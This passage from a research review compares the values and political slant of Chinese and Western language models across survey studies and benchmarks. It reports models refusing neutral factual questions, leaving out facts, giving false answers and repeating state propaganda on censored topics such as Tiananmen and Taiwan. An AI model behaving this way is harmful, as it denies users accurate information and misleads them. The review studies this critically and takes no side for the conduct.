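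This test is strict because adding the two kinds of noise gives a larger total than the usual formula for independent errors. The ratio also rises when models agree with one another, even if each answers consistently. The results are a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but broad positions were more reliable. With the neutral instruction, all ten models that gave enough answers to be placed on the map were in its self-expression half.

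Models can also favour an answer because of its label or position. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4 chose the answer in the same position up to 92 per cent of the time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 43 models tended to choose the option labelled A even when researchers shuffled the options. Telling a model that the order is random does not solve the problem. Asking every question in both orders and averaging the results largely corrects the bias, but doubles the number of queries.

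Multiple-choice questions may also draw out a view that a model would not give in a free-text answer. In a check for CDEval, an earlier test of cultural values, five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. Didenko and colleagues report conflicting evidence about the general effect of answer format. Kabir and colleagues found stronger cultural alignment effects when models could answer freely, whereas Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers in both formats. The evaluation company Vals AI has found that answer format also changes results on political questions.

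STONIC, a 2026 test of open-weight models, compared each model's scores on a Schwartz questionnaire with the values the model expressed when it completed descriptions of situations in its own words. The median rank correlation was 0.04, so the questionnaire scores were almost no help in predicting the values expressed in free text.

### Refusals and translation

When models refuse to answer survey questions, researchers may have to leave them out of the comparison. Haslett and colleagues left five of the 20 models out of their main WVS comparison because those models refused some questions in every run. Nguyen and Ahmad could not place two of their 12 models on the map because Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer the question about national pride.

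Researchers can keep a model in the analysis by dropping only the questions it refused, but this changes the comparison. If the model in the worked example refused to rate act 1, its similarity to country B would rise from −0.04 over all four acts to 0.39 over the remaining three. The problem is likely to be worst on contested subjects, where models refuse more often and populations may differ most. Counting a refusal as a conservative answer would not be a good solution either because, as Didenko and colleagues point out, refusals partly reflect regulation and safety policies, which vary between countries.

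Translation can itself cause differences between a model's answers in two languages. The WVS has official versions in more than 50 languages, and Liu and colleagues took their translated questions from these. They translated their own instructions with GPT-4 and checked them by hand. New tests have no official translations. In GYROval, which exists in English and Russian, one Russian item has less than a third as many words as the English original. A model could answer such an item differently in Russian because of the missing detail rather than the values common in Russian text.

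### GYROval's test of stability

GYROval tests whether models keep their positions relative to one another when the circumstances change. It consists of 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible courses of action. Half measure secular against sacred values, and half measure emancipative against obedient values, such as personal choice against conformity. These axes derive from the WVS map. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it chooses the secular or emancipative action.

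The scenarios cover seven themes, including family, work and education. In them, the model may advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge another person's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues gave the English version to 20 models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Max, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian models, and ran every scenario at least 30 times. They also tested eleven of the models in Russian and at a second temperature.

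The researchers compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. The value expected by chance depends on the number of rankings.

| What changed | Rankings compared | W expected by chance | W, emancipative axis | W, secular axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Theme | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
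| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

In every case, the rankings agreed more than expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both axes. Some mid-ranked models, though, moved 9 to 14 places when the role changed.

The scores were much less stable than the rankings. The models' average share of secular and emancipative choices was 0.80 when they judged someone else's behaviour but 0.57 when they acted as agents. Qwen3 Max's emancipative score varied by 0.37 between roles, compared with 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek V3.2 varied by only 0.07 on that axis but by 0.36 on the secular one. A researcher who asked DeepSeek for advice about religion could therefore report quite different values from one who had it act for a user. Switching to Russian moved scores less, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average.

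The GYROval researchers always presented each scenario's two options in a fixed order, which could make the rankings look more stable than they are. Among the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, the secular or emancipative option came second in 129. A model that tended to choose the second option would get a high score, and if it did so in every role and language, it would also keep its rank. An early trial found no substantial effect of order, but the records lack its sample size and the names of the models. The researchers plan to repeat the test with the options reversed.

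The test also has no human respondents, so it can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more emancipative choices than GPT-5, but not which model is closer to Kenyans. The WVS has human answers, but models may have memorised its published questions. New scenarios reduce that risk but can make answers less stable. Didenko and colleagues note that when Nguyen and Ahmad restored the original survey wording of their least stable item, its noise-to-signal ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

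### Whether the answers predict behaviour

People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with what they do, but Tao and colleagues warn against assuming the same of language models. The few direct tests have found only weak correlations. Kovač and colleagues, cited by Didenko and colleagues, compared the values that models expressed with their choices in a donation task and found correlations below 0.3. Shen and colleagues found similarly weak correlations, some of them negative, between a model's values and its ratings of related actions.

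One possible reason is that models tend to agree with statements whatever their content. Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 psychological questionnaires, which often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed with one kind tended to reject the other (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), while the models tended to agree with both (0.61 to 0.81).

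Agreeing with any of the MFQ-2's 36 statements raises a score, so a model that agreed with everything would appear to value authority, purity and equality strongly. Centring the ratings corrects for a uniform tendency to agree, but not for one that is stronger for some kinds of statement than for others.

Other researchers defend the use of surveys. Rozen et al. found that, with suitable prompts, models' answers reproduced the structure of Schwartz's theory, in which some values go together and others conflict. Abdulhai et al. and Hadar-Shoval et al. checked models' answers against evidence from outside the questionnaires. These results suggest that the answers can reflect more than a tendency to agree, although the finding by Rozen et al. depends on the wording of the prompt.

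Welzel and several other survey researchers reject the requirement that a scale work in exactly the same way everywhere before it is used to compare countries. Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring this requirement distorts conclusions. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Sokolov which found that Welzel's own index of emancipative values doesn't meet the requirement among human respondents, except for its questions on personal choice. Critics who reject surveys of models for failing to meet it would also have to reject many comparisons between human populations.

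Didenko and colleagues offer a further defence based on the internal workings of four open-weight models. They identified patterns of activity that differed between the two kinds of choice. Inserting these patterns into a model as it processed a scenario reversed its answer in 50 to 100 per cent of cases, so the answers depend on internal activity that researchers can identify and change. However, the team did not run the same experiment on its control scenarios. The secular or emancipative option nearly always came second, so the patterns could represent a preference for the second option instead of a value.

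## Whether Chinese and Western models express different moral values

If Chinese models express Chinese values, they should answer moral questions more like people in China than like people in the United States. Several research teams have tested this with questions about subjects such as sex, punishment and work. Most found that Chinese models answer more like Americans, but a few found a distinctly Chinese pattern in at least some models.

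### Twenty models and two surveys

Haslett and colleagues compared ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5, with ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model rated the 36 statements of the MFQ-2 and the 19 actions in the ethics part of the WVS, in both English and Chinese. In each language, the researchers told the model that it was Chinese, told it that it was American, or did not mention nationality. They ran each of these six conditions 20 times.

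The human ratings came from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the MFQ-2, and 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the WVS. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between each person's ratings and each model's, after removing differences in how respondents use the scale. They then used a regression to estimate how much the similarity depended on the respondent's nationality and the model's origin.

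The main comparison used no personas. It compared Chinese respondents with answers in Chinese and American respondents with answers in English, which should have helped the models resemble the Chinese respondents. Even so, on the WVS the models' similarity to a Chinese respondent was on average 0.30 lower than to an American. This gap differed by only 0.03 between Chinese and American models (the interaction between nationality and origin), so it was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones. On the MFQ-2 the gap was about 0.175, and the researchers found no evidence that it depended on where a model came from.

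The main WVS result covers only eight Chinese and seven American models, because Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2 and Ernie 4.5 refused some questions, such as the one on abortion. More models answered when given a persona, so the researchers excluded only DeepSeek-V2, GPT-4 and Yi-34B from that analysis. The models' answers still leaned towards those of the American respondents.

The MFQ-2 result needs more caution because even the Chinese respondents' average ratings were slightly more similar to the ratings of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This suggests that the Chinese respondents varied more among themselves, which would make them harder to match whatever values a model had. This variation can't explain the whole gap in similarity to the two groups, though, because the gap was much larger for each of the 20 models than for the Chinese average.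 On the WVS, the Chinese average was closer to Chinese individuals.

The personas and languages had small effects. The table gives the average gain in similarity when each feature matched the respondents' country.

| What matched the respondents | Gain on the MFQ-2 | Gain on the WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the survey | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Nationality in the persona | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model's origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |

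For a user who wants more typically Chinese answers, writing in Chinese would therefore help more than switching to a Chinese model, though neither would help much. On the WVS, a Chinese persona helped American models give such answers slightly more than it helped Chinese models.

### The questions behind the gap

To find out which topics caused the gap, Haslett and colleagues removed one part of a survey at a time and recalculated the similarities. On the MFQ-2, only removing the statements about care narrowed the gap, by 0.056, or about a third. The models and the American respondents rated care above every other moral concern, whereas Chinese respondents gave it only average ratings. Chinese and American models did not differ noticeably in how they rated care.

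Removing the statements about authority or loyalty widened the gap between the models and Chinese respondents, so the two were comparatively close on those subjects. But this result describes all 20 models as a group, and half of them are American, so it doesn't show that state-aligned text teaches models to respect authority.

Four questions on the World Values Survey contributed most to a gap of about 0.28. Removing the question on homosexuality narrowed the gap by 0.028, the one on corporal punishment by 0.025, the one on casual sex by 0.019 and the one on claiming government benefits illegally by 0.018. The questions on abortion and divorce had smaller effects. Chinese respondents considered homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than American respondents and the models did, and corporal punishment and benefit fraud more justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly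 more justifiable than American models did, the opposite of what one would expect if they had absorbed the Chinese public's views.

No single question explains most of the gap, so the American lean is fairly broad. But the 19 actions cover a limited part of morality. They include nothing about caring for elderly parents or putting a group's interests before one's own, the subjects people most often use to contrast China with the West.

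### Hofstede's questionnaire

Hofstede's questionnaire does cover individualism and the acceptance of unequal power. In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, James Luther and Donald Brown gave its 24 questions to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and four OpenAI models. They used the same combinations of two languages and three personas as Haslett and colleagues, and collected 20 complete surveys for each combination. They converted the answers into scores from about 0 to 100 on Hofstede's six dimensions, then added up the differences from each country's scores. A total of 90 or less counted as strong alignment, and one between 90 and 120 as soft alignment.

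When prompted in English without a persona, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, closer than any OpenAI model. DeepSeek-V3.1 was 76.25 points away and GPT-5 was 76.75. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, even when prompted in Chinese and told to answer as a Chinese person. The only strong match with China was an American model, GPT-4.1, at 89.25 points when prompted in Chinese. GPT-4 was also closer to China (127.75 points) than to the United States (191.75) when prompted in English, although neither distance counts as a match.

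Luther and Brown asked how "the average person" feels, rather than how the respondent feels, so that the models would answer. When the prompt named no country, a model may well have described an average American. This weakens the results without a persona more than those with one, because a Chinese persona specifies a country. Even with that persona, the DeepSeek models failed to match China.

Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, used the same questionnaire. They tested five Chinese and five American models in 20 languages and told each one to answer as an average person from one of 20 countries. The models tended to give every country similar, middling answers. This made countries with middling cultures look well matched by accident, so the researchers calculated a ratio instead:

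deviation ratio = country's distance from the global average ÷ model's distance from the country

A ratio above 1 means the model's answers were closer to the country than the global average was. Across all ten models, the United States scored 1.99 and China 0.87, so the global average would have described China better than the models did. Chinese models matched American culture better than the American models did, whether the researchers asked in English or Chinese.

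Sukiennik and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing conclude that there is no need to worry about Chinese models imposing misaligned values on users, because the models match American culture so well. This conclusion depends on treating American culture as the standard for everyone.

### Simulating citizens

Some researchers test whether a model can predict the opinions of particular groups, which requires knowledge of a society rather than agreement with it. A model might still be better at predicting opinions in its developer's home country, because Chinese companies, for example, could have more text by and about ordinary Chinese people.

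Qi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?*, found no general advantage of this kind. They gave five models details of real survey respondents, such as age, gender, education and income, and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The respondents were 2,457 Americans from a 2020 election study and 2,000 people from Zuobiao, a large online survey in China. On a scale where 1 means every prediction was correct, DeepSeek-V3 beat the other models by only 0.01 on two Chinese topics, foreign aid and individualism. Its clearest lead was on an American topic, abortion, where it scored 0.53 and the next best model scored 0.46. The researchers excluded DeepSeek-R1 because an average of 57 per cent of its answers were unusable.

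On one question, which asked whether rich people deserve better medical services, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored 0.54 at predicting Chinese opinion, compared with 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3. The higher score may not reflect a better understanding of Chinese opinion, because Qwen2.5 gave the same answer 99.89 per cent of the time when the description mentioned a low income, and that answer was right for just over half of the low-income respondents. The Chinese sample is also unusual, since 1,662 of the 2,000 respondents had a college degree.

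Czolgowski and Iyasele asked three small models to answer as people of different ages, sexes and education levels in China, Poland and the United States. None of the models matched its home country best. The worst match in the study was between Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and the Chinese groups, but Qwen3-4B had about a third as many parameters as the American and Polish models, which may explain some of the difference.

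### Studies that found a Chinese pattern

In a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*, Kan, He and colleagues (2026) report that Western models consistently put individualistic ideas such as autonomy first, while Chinese models prefer relational ones such as harmony. They attribute this to "cultural imprinting", which they think happens in pretraining and again when developers refine a model with human feedback. Harmony is one of the twelve core socialist values, so a Chinese developer that trains a model to comply with the regulations could strengthen that preference without intending to reproduce popular morality.

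An older study by Xuelin Liu and colleagues, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, similarly found that GPT-3.5 and Gemini gave individualist answers, whereas ChatGLM-2 and Ernie gave collectivist ones. Its only human respondents were 30 Chinese university students, whom the researchers treated as a stand-in for Western opinion.

*Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (Segerer, 2025) tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 with a 40-item version of Schwartz's values questionnaire. All three models rated concern for others highest, including helping people and protecting nature. DeepSeek rated power and achievement much lower than the other two did, which fits the idea that collectivist cultures discourage personal ambition.

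The answers DeepSeek gave alongside its ratings suggest a simpler reason. Asked about a person who wants to impress others, it replied that as an AI it had no personal goals or ambitions. Gemini also denied any personal desire to impress, but chose "a little like me", reasoning that its developers judge it on its performance. The two models interpreted the question differently, and a low rating from DeepSeek did not mean it disapproved of ambition. Segerer acknowledges that the result could reflect a design choice about how a chatbot should describe itself.

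Other parts of the result also fit the cultural explanation poorly. Segerer had predicted that DeepSeek would rate concern for others higher than the Western models did, but it did not. The three models gave similar ratings to security, conformity and tradition, the values where a Confucian outlook should be easiest to see. The estimate for power and achievement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.28 to −0.10, and the study had no human respondents for comparison.

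The most detailed evidence for a national pattern comes from *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They used four models to label which of Hofstede's dimensions each statement concerned and what agreement with it implied. For example, agreeing to ban unpaid internships counted as rejecting unequal power. The researchers then asked GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 in English, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 in Chinese, whether they agreed with each statement.

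The two American models tended to support a ban on unpaid internships, a shorter working year, and a person's right to decide when to die, while the two Chinese models tended to oppose all three. Overall, the differences between the two pairs of models followed the differences between Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

However, that comparison used only the statements on which the two pairs disagreed. Leaving out every statement on which they agreed makes the groups look further apart than they are. The averages over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to 2, show a less orderly pattern:

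| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

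Negru and colleagues conclude that Qwen matches Chinese values closely on all six dimensions but DeepSeek does not. DeepSeek was less accepting of unequal power than GPT-4.1 and the most indulgent of the four models. Llama was closer to DeepSeek than to GPT-4.1 on five of the six dimensions. On every dimension, the gap between the two American models was larger than the gap between the American and Chinese averages. With only two models from each country, a difference between national averages could easily come from the choice of models.

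The scoring has weaknesses too. The four model families that took the test also helped define what the statements measured. Four people checked a sample of the scores, but their backgrounds were American and European. The Chinese version came from Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked it. Some scores are debatable. A model that answered that Britain should stay in the European Union rather than accept a hard Brexit received a higher score for avoiding uncertainty, although the answer might simply reflect support for membership.

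### Why the results conflict

Some of the studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they make different comparisons. Kan and colleagues reported a difference between two groups of models, whereas Haslett and colleagues measured how close each group's answers are to people's. Suppose Chinese respondents rate the importance of harmony at 9 out of 10 and Americans rate it at 3. If Chinese models rate it at 5 and Western models at 4, the Chinese models rate harmony higher than the Western models do, but their rating is closer to the Americans' than to the Chinese respondents'. The small interaction on the WVS is a result of this kind.

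The results could also depend on an unusual model, since Segerer tested only one Chinese model and Negru and colleagues tested two. Both studies included DeepSeek-R1. Segerer interpreted its low ratings for power as a collectivist trait, while Negru and colleagues interpreted its answers opposing unequal power as a Western one. Both interpretations are possible, because a person can reject power out of modesty or out of a belief in equality. Negru and colleagues also suggest that Qwen and DeepSeek may reflect different sides of Chinese culture, with Qwen closer to Confucian hierarchy and DeepSeek closer to socialist equality. This explanation would be hard to disprove, because almost any score could then count as Chinese.

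The instruments also cover different subjects, and a model can be individualist about one and deferential about another. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas and compared the advice with WVS opinion in the user's country. On a five-point scale, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. It was most individualist about arranged marriages and women's careers after marriage. But when users asked whether to challenge a manager, it was 0.26 points more deferential than local opinion. These models would therefore look very Western on a test with many questions about marriage, but might not on a test about the workplace.

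Jeripity Venkata also argues that a model may answer an obvious values questionnaire more carefully than it answers someone who wants advice. Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared four Chinese and four American models in *LLM-GLOBE* and likewise concluded that open-ended tasks are a more promising way to study cultural values than fixed options. Jeripity Venkata tested no Chinese models, but trying the same dilemmas on them would be a useful check on Haslett and colleagues' results, because the dilemmas resemble what people ask chatbots.

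Even so, the finding that Chinese models lean American has broader support. Teams in Hong Kong, Beijing and Virginia have reported it, using the MFQ-2, the WVS and Hofstede's questionnaire. The evidence for a Chinese pattern comes from fewer models and, in Negru and colleagues' study, holds for Qwen but not for DeepSeek. It shows that some Chinese models differ from some Western ones, but not that Chinese models share a Chinese morality.

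### Differences within one laboratory

If a model's origin determined its values, models from the same developer should have similar values. The Economist tested this indirectly in June 2026 by placing 25 models on the WVS map. According to *AI Worldviews*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026), most of the models were in the self-expression half, far from the populations of most countries.

Some of the models closest to each other came from different countries. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were nearly identical, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was next to Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash at the far end of self-expression. But DeepSeek R1 and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the models' range from traditional to secular. Grok gave more traditional answers than the other American models.

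Nguyen and Ahmad showed that small changes in wording can move a model a long way on this map, so some of the distance between the two DeepSeek models could be noise. If most of it is real, a result for one version of DeepSeek may not hold for the next. In that case, the findings of Haslett and colleagues, Luther and Brown, and Negru and colleagues may not apply to newer models, since all three studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier.

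### Why Chinese models resemble Americans

Researchers can only infer the causes of any differences between the models. Karinshak and colleagues defined Chinese models as those trained mainly on Chinese text, and Segerer assumed that DeepSeek's models fit this description. But Haslett and colleagues point out that DeepSeek has not revealed what text it trains them on.

English text from the web is one likely cause. About half of the text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, is in English, so a Chinese developer that needs as much text as possible will probably use a lot of English. Sukiennik and colleagues found that models matched a country's culture better when more of the web was in its main language. That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the United States was far ahead of every other country on both measures and largely determined the result. The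 researchers also counted all English text towards the United States, including pages from Britain, India and Nigeria.

Distillation could pass American values on more directly. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of GPT models, and DeepSeek's chatbot has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. The close match between GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in The Economist's test is consistent with distillation. In Luther and Brown's results, though, DeepSeek-V3 was much closer to American culture than GPT-4 was, so it can't simply have copied GPT-4's answers. GPT-4o, at 86.5 points from the United States, would be a more plausible teacher model. Distillation also wouldn't explain how the teacher model acquired its values.

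Post-training is another possible explanation. Developers in both countries commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and avoiding harm is close to what the MFQ-2 measures as care. This fits the high care ratings of both Chinese and American models and the concern for others in all three of Segerer's models. It explains only part of the gap, since two-thirds of the gap remained after the care statements were removed from the MFQ-2.

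Harmlessness explains less of the WVS results, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Rating corporal punishment as unjustifiable treats it as harm, but a parent who approves of it may see it as necessary discipline. Haslett and colleagues argue that the harmlessness principle seems neutral but contains liberal assumptions of this kind. A Chinese company that uses the standard training methods may also adopt these assumptions.

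Values are fairly easy to change at this stage. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained the Polish model Bielik on fewer than 1,200 examples, which took under 15 minutes on a single chip, and reduced its mismatch with survey answers by 16.8 per cent. As a side effect, the groups that Bielik matched worst changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people. A small team shifted the model's answers with little data and computing time, so a large Chinese company could presumably move its models closer to Chinese public opinion if it wanted to.

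Chinese companies have little legal reason to correct their models' American lean on private morality. The regulations penalise output critical of the Party's rule, but none of the twelve core socialist values concerns casual sex or divorce. A model could therefore give approved answers about politics and American ones about private life. Haslett and colleagues think Chinese companies may have chosen the American lean deliberately, but that it more likely resulted from the available text and the usual training methods.

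Researchers could test these explanations using models with open weights, by giving the same survey to the base version of a Qwen or DeepSeek model, which has only been pretrained, and to the finished chatbot. If the base version already leaned American, the most likely cause would be the pretraining text, including any Western model outputs in it. If the lean appeared only in the chatbot, it would have to come from post-training.

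## How Chinese and Western models differ on political questions

Chinese and Western models give similar answers about divorce and casual sex, but differ much more on subjects that the Chinese government censors. Early Chinese models often refused to discuss these subjects. Most newer models answer, often by repeating the government's position, although some criticise it openly. Western models also have political slants, and some repeat the Chinese government's claims when people write to them in Chinese.

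### Forms of political slant

When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused to answer, possibly because of nearby rock inscriptions that praise Mao Zedong. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that the answer is missing, though not why.

An omission is a reply that leaves out important facts. When Pan and Xu asked a Chinese model about internet censorship, it did not mention the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. It wrote instead that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law".

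One false answer described the dissident Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist. Some models dispute the question's premise instead of inventing facts. One replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. That may be literally true, but Pan and Xu counted the answer as completely inaccurate because it did not convey who he is.

Official framing means answering with a government's terms and claims. When CEIAS asked Qwen 3.5 about the national cuisine of Taiwan, the model first called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China", then presented the island's food as part of Chinese cuisine. Everything it wrote about the food could still be correct. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that this kind of slant is harder to detect than a refusal, especially for readers unfamiliar with the official vocabulary.

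A model can also favour a leader by judging that person more generously than other models do. DeepSeek, for example, rated Xi Jinping higher than three Western models did in a test by Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*

Researchers can find most refusals by searching a model's answers for apologies, but they need to know what a full answer should contain to find an omission. A study that counts only refusals may therefore miss most of the model's slant.

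### Refusals in early Chinese models

Pan and Xu took their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, though they obtained fewer for Ernie Bot. They tested every model in both Chinese and English except Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

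| Model | Year | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The method for finding refusals matched other evaluations, including human ones, more than 90 per cent of the time. The method for judging accuracy matched human judgments only 83 per cent of the time, so Baichuan's 8 per cent is not meaningfully different from the GPT models' 6 to 10 per cent. DeepSeek's 22 per cent is more likely to reflect a real difference. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after the researchers excluded refusals.

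Besides censorship, the gap might exist because the Chinese models were less capable or because their training text contained little about protests and dissidents. To test the first possibility, Pan and Xu separately examined 30 less sensitive questions on subjects covered by the Chinese search engine Baidu, such as regulations and top leaders. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap with the American models shrank. A general lack of ability should have affected both sets of questions.

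They tested the second possibility, that Chinese training text has gaps, by comparing questions asked in Chinese and in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if there were such gaps. But this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so the gaps cannot be the whole explanation.

These checks make deliberate restriction a likely explanation, but they do not prove that the Interim Measures caused it. ChatGLM, released before the Measures took effect, refused least often of the Chinese models, which is consistent with regulation having increased refusals. However, Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain this. They compared different models rather than the same models before and after the rules changed, and they acknowledge that training text and engineering choices may have contributed.

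The choice of questions also limits the comparison. All 145 concern Chinese politics, and most concern matters that Beijing suppresses, so American developers had little reason to restrict their models' answers. The results cannot show how often American models refuse questions that are sensitive in the United States.

Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and DeepSeek has released several newer versions since the one tested. The percentages therefore describe how Chinese companies first handled political questions and are a poor guide to what a user will see today.

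### From refusals to official answers

In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) tested much newer models for the evaluation company Vals AI. He asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China, which they could answer in their own words. Some questions were factual, while others called for an opinion or a judgment about what ought to happen.

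DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed official positions instead, though they could also be critical. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and referred to documentation by the United Nations, journalists and several governments.

Ozerov's main chart covers 25 models and appears to list them from most to least pro-China. The first six are Chinese, starting with DeepSeek R1, which is almost two years old, and Qwen3.8 Max. After that the order is more mixed. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, comes seventh, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon is above MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. A model's country of origin therefore helps predict its lean, but there are exceptions on both sides.

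A model's political lean also depends on the language people use with it. Most models gave answers more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, and the differences were much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. Answers in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, were slightly less favourable than those in Simplified Chinese, the script used on the mainland.

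Ozerov suspected that models infer from a prompt's language what kind of answer the user expects. To test this, he added a system prompt that placed the model inside a company in a particular country. Some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States. A stated location may have less effect in a consumer app. *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with accounts set to New York and prompts in Simplified Chinese, and all three still gave answers that matched Beijing's positions.

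Chinese models usually showed less pro-China lean when Ozerov ran them as coding agents, with software that lets a model use tools to carry out tasks. They refused less often and endorsed fewer official positions. An Indonesian programmer who uses Qwen as an agent might therefore encounter less slant than a student who chats with it in Chinese. But in some routine tasks, models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official terms that imply Taiwan belongs to China.

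*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports even more official framing in Chinese-language answers. Reviewers read 32 answers from each of four models to questions that are sensitive for the Communist Party. They found official framing in 94 per cent of Qwen's answers and 78 per cent of DeepSeek's, and factual errors in 34 per cent of DeepSeek's. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 questions in English, including provocative ones about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

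The German company Aleph Alpha published a larger benchmark on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the company chose 967 questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and internet censorship, then sorted the models' answers into balanced explanations, official positions, evasions and refusals. Six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers 17 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 per cent for Mistral Small. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of the questions, which is consistent with Ozerov's finding that DeepSeek still relies heavily on refusals.

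Aleph Alpha also found the Party line in 17 per cent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American company Nvidia. It attributed this to about 3,500 training examples that DeepSeek and Qwen models had helped to produce, less than 0.04 per cent of the 9.3 million total. So few examples could matter if they covered political questions that few others covered, but Aleph Alpha inferred the cause and did not test it by retraining the model without them.

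Governments have also tested Chinese models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it used for comparison. CEIAS cites a 2026 report in which Estonia's foreign intelligence service accused DeepSeek of concealing key information about Estonian security and inserting Chinese propaganda. Both agencies have a political interest in the subject, since the United States competes with China in AI and Estonia regards the model's behaviour as a threat.

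### Separating censorship from other refusals

A model may refuse to discuss a claim about China for the same reason it refuses to write any political propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with organised attempts to manipulate public opinion (information operations). Chinese models complied less often than most Western ones, which could make them look safer. To find out why, the researchers added 50 fact-based claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

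Ten of the 19 models complied with these requests almost as often as with other political requests, with a drop of less than 10 percentage points. But political censorship explained part of the low compliance of two Chinese developers' models, and some of that censorship came from the provider's filters rather than the model. A safety test that credits every refusal would reward this censorship.

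Varying the wording of a question can help show whether a model refuses because of the subject or because of how the user raises it. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Chinese models refused even the neutral question "What happened at Tiananmen Square?", which suggests that they were reacting to the subject. Microsoft's Phi-4 became more likely to refuse as the wording became more provocative, so it seems to have been reacting to the phrasing.

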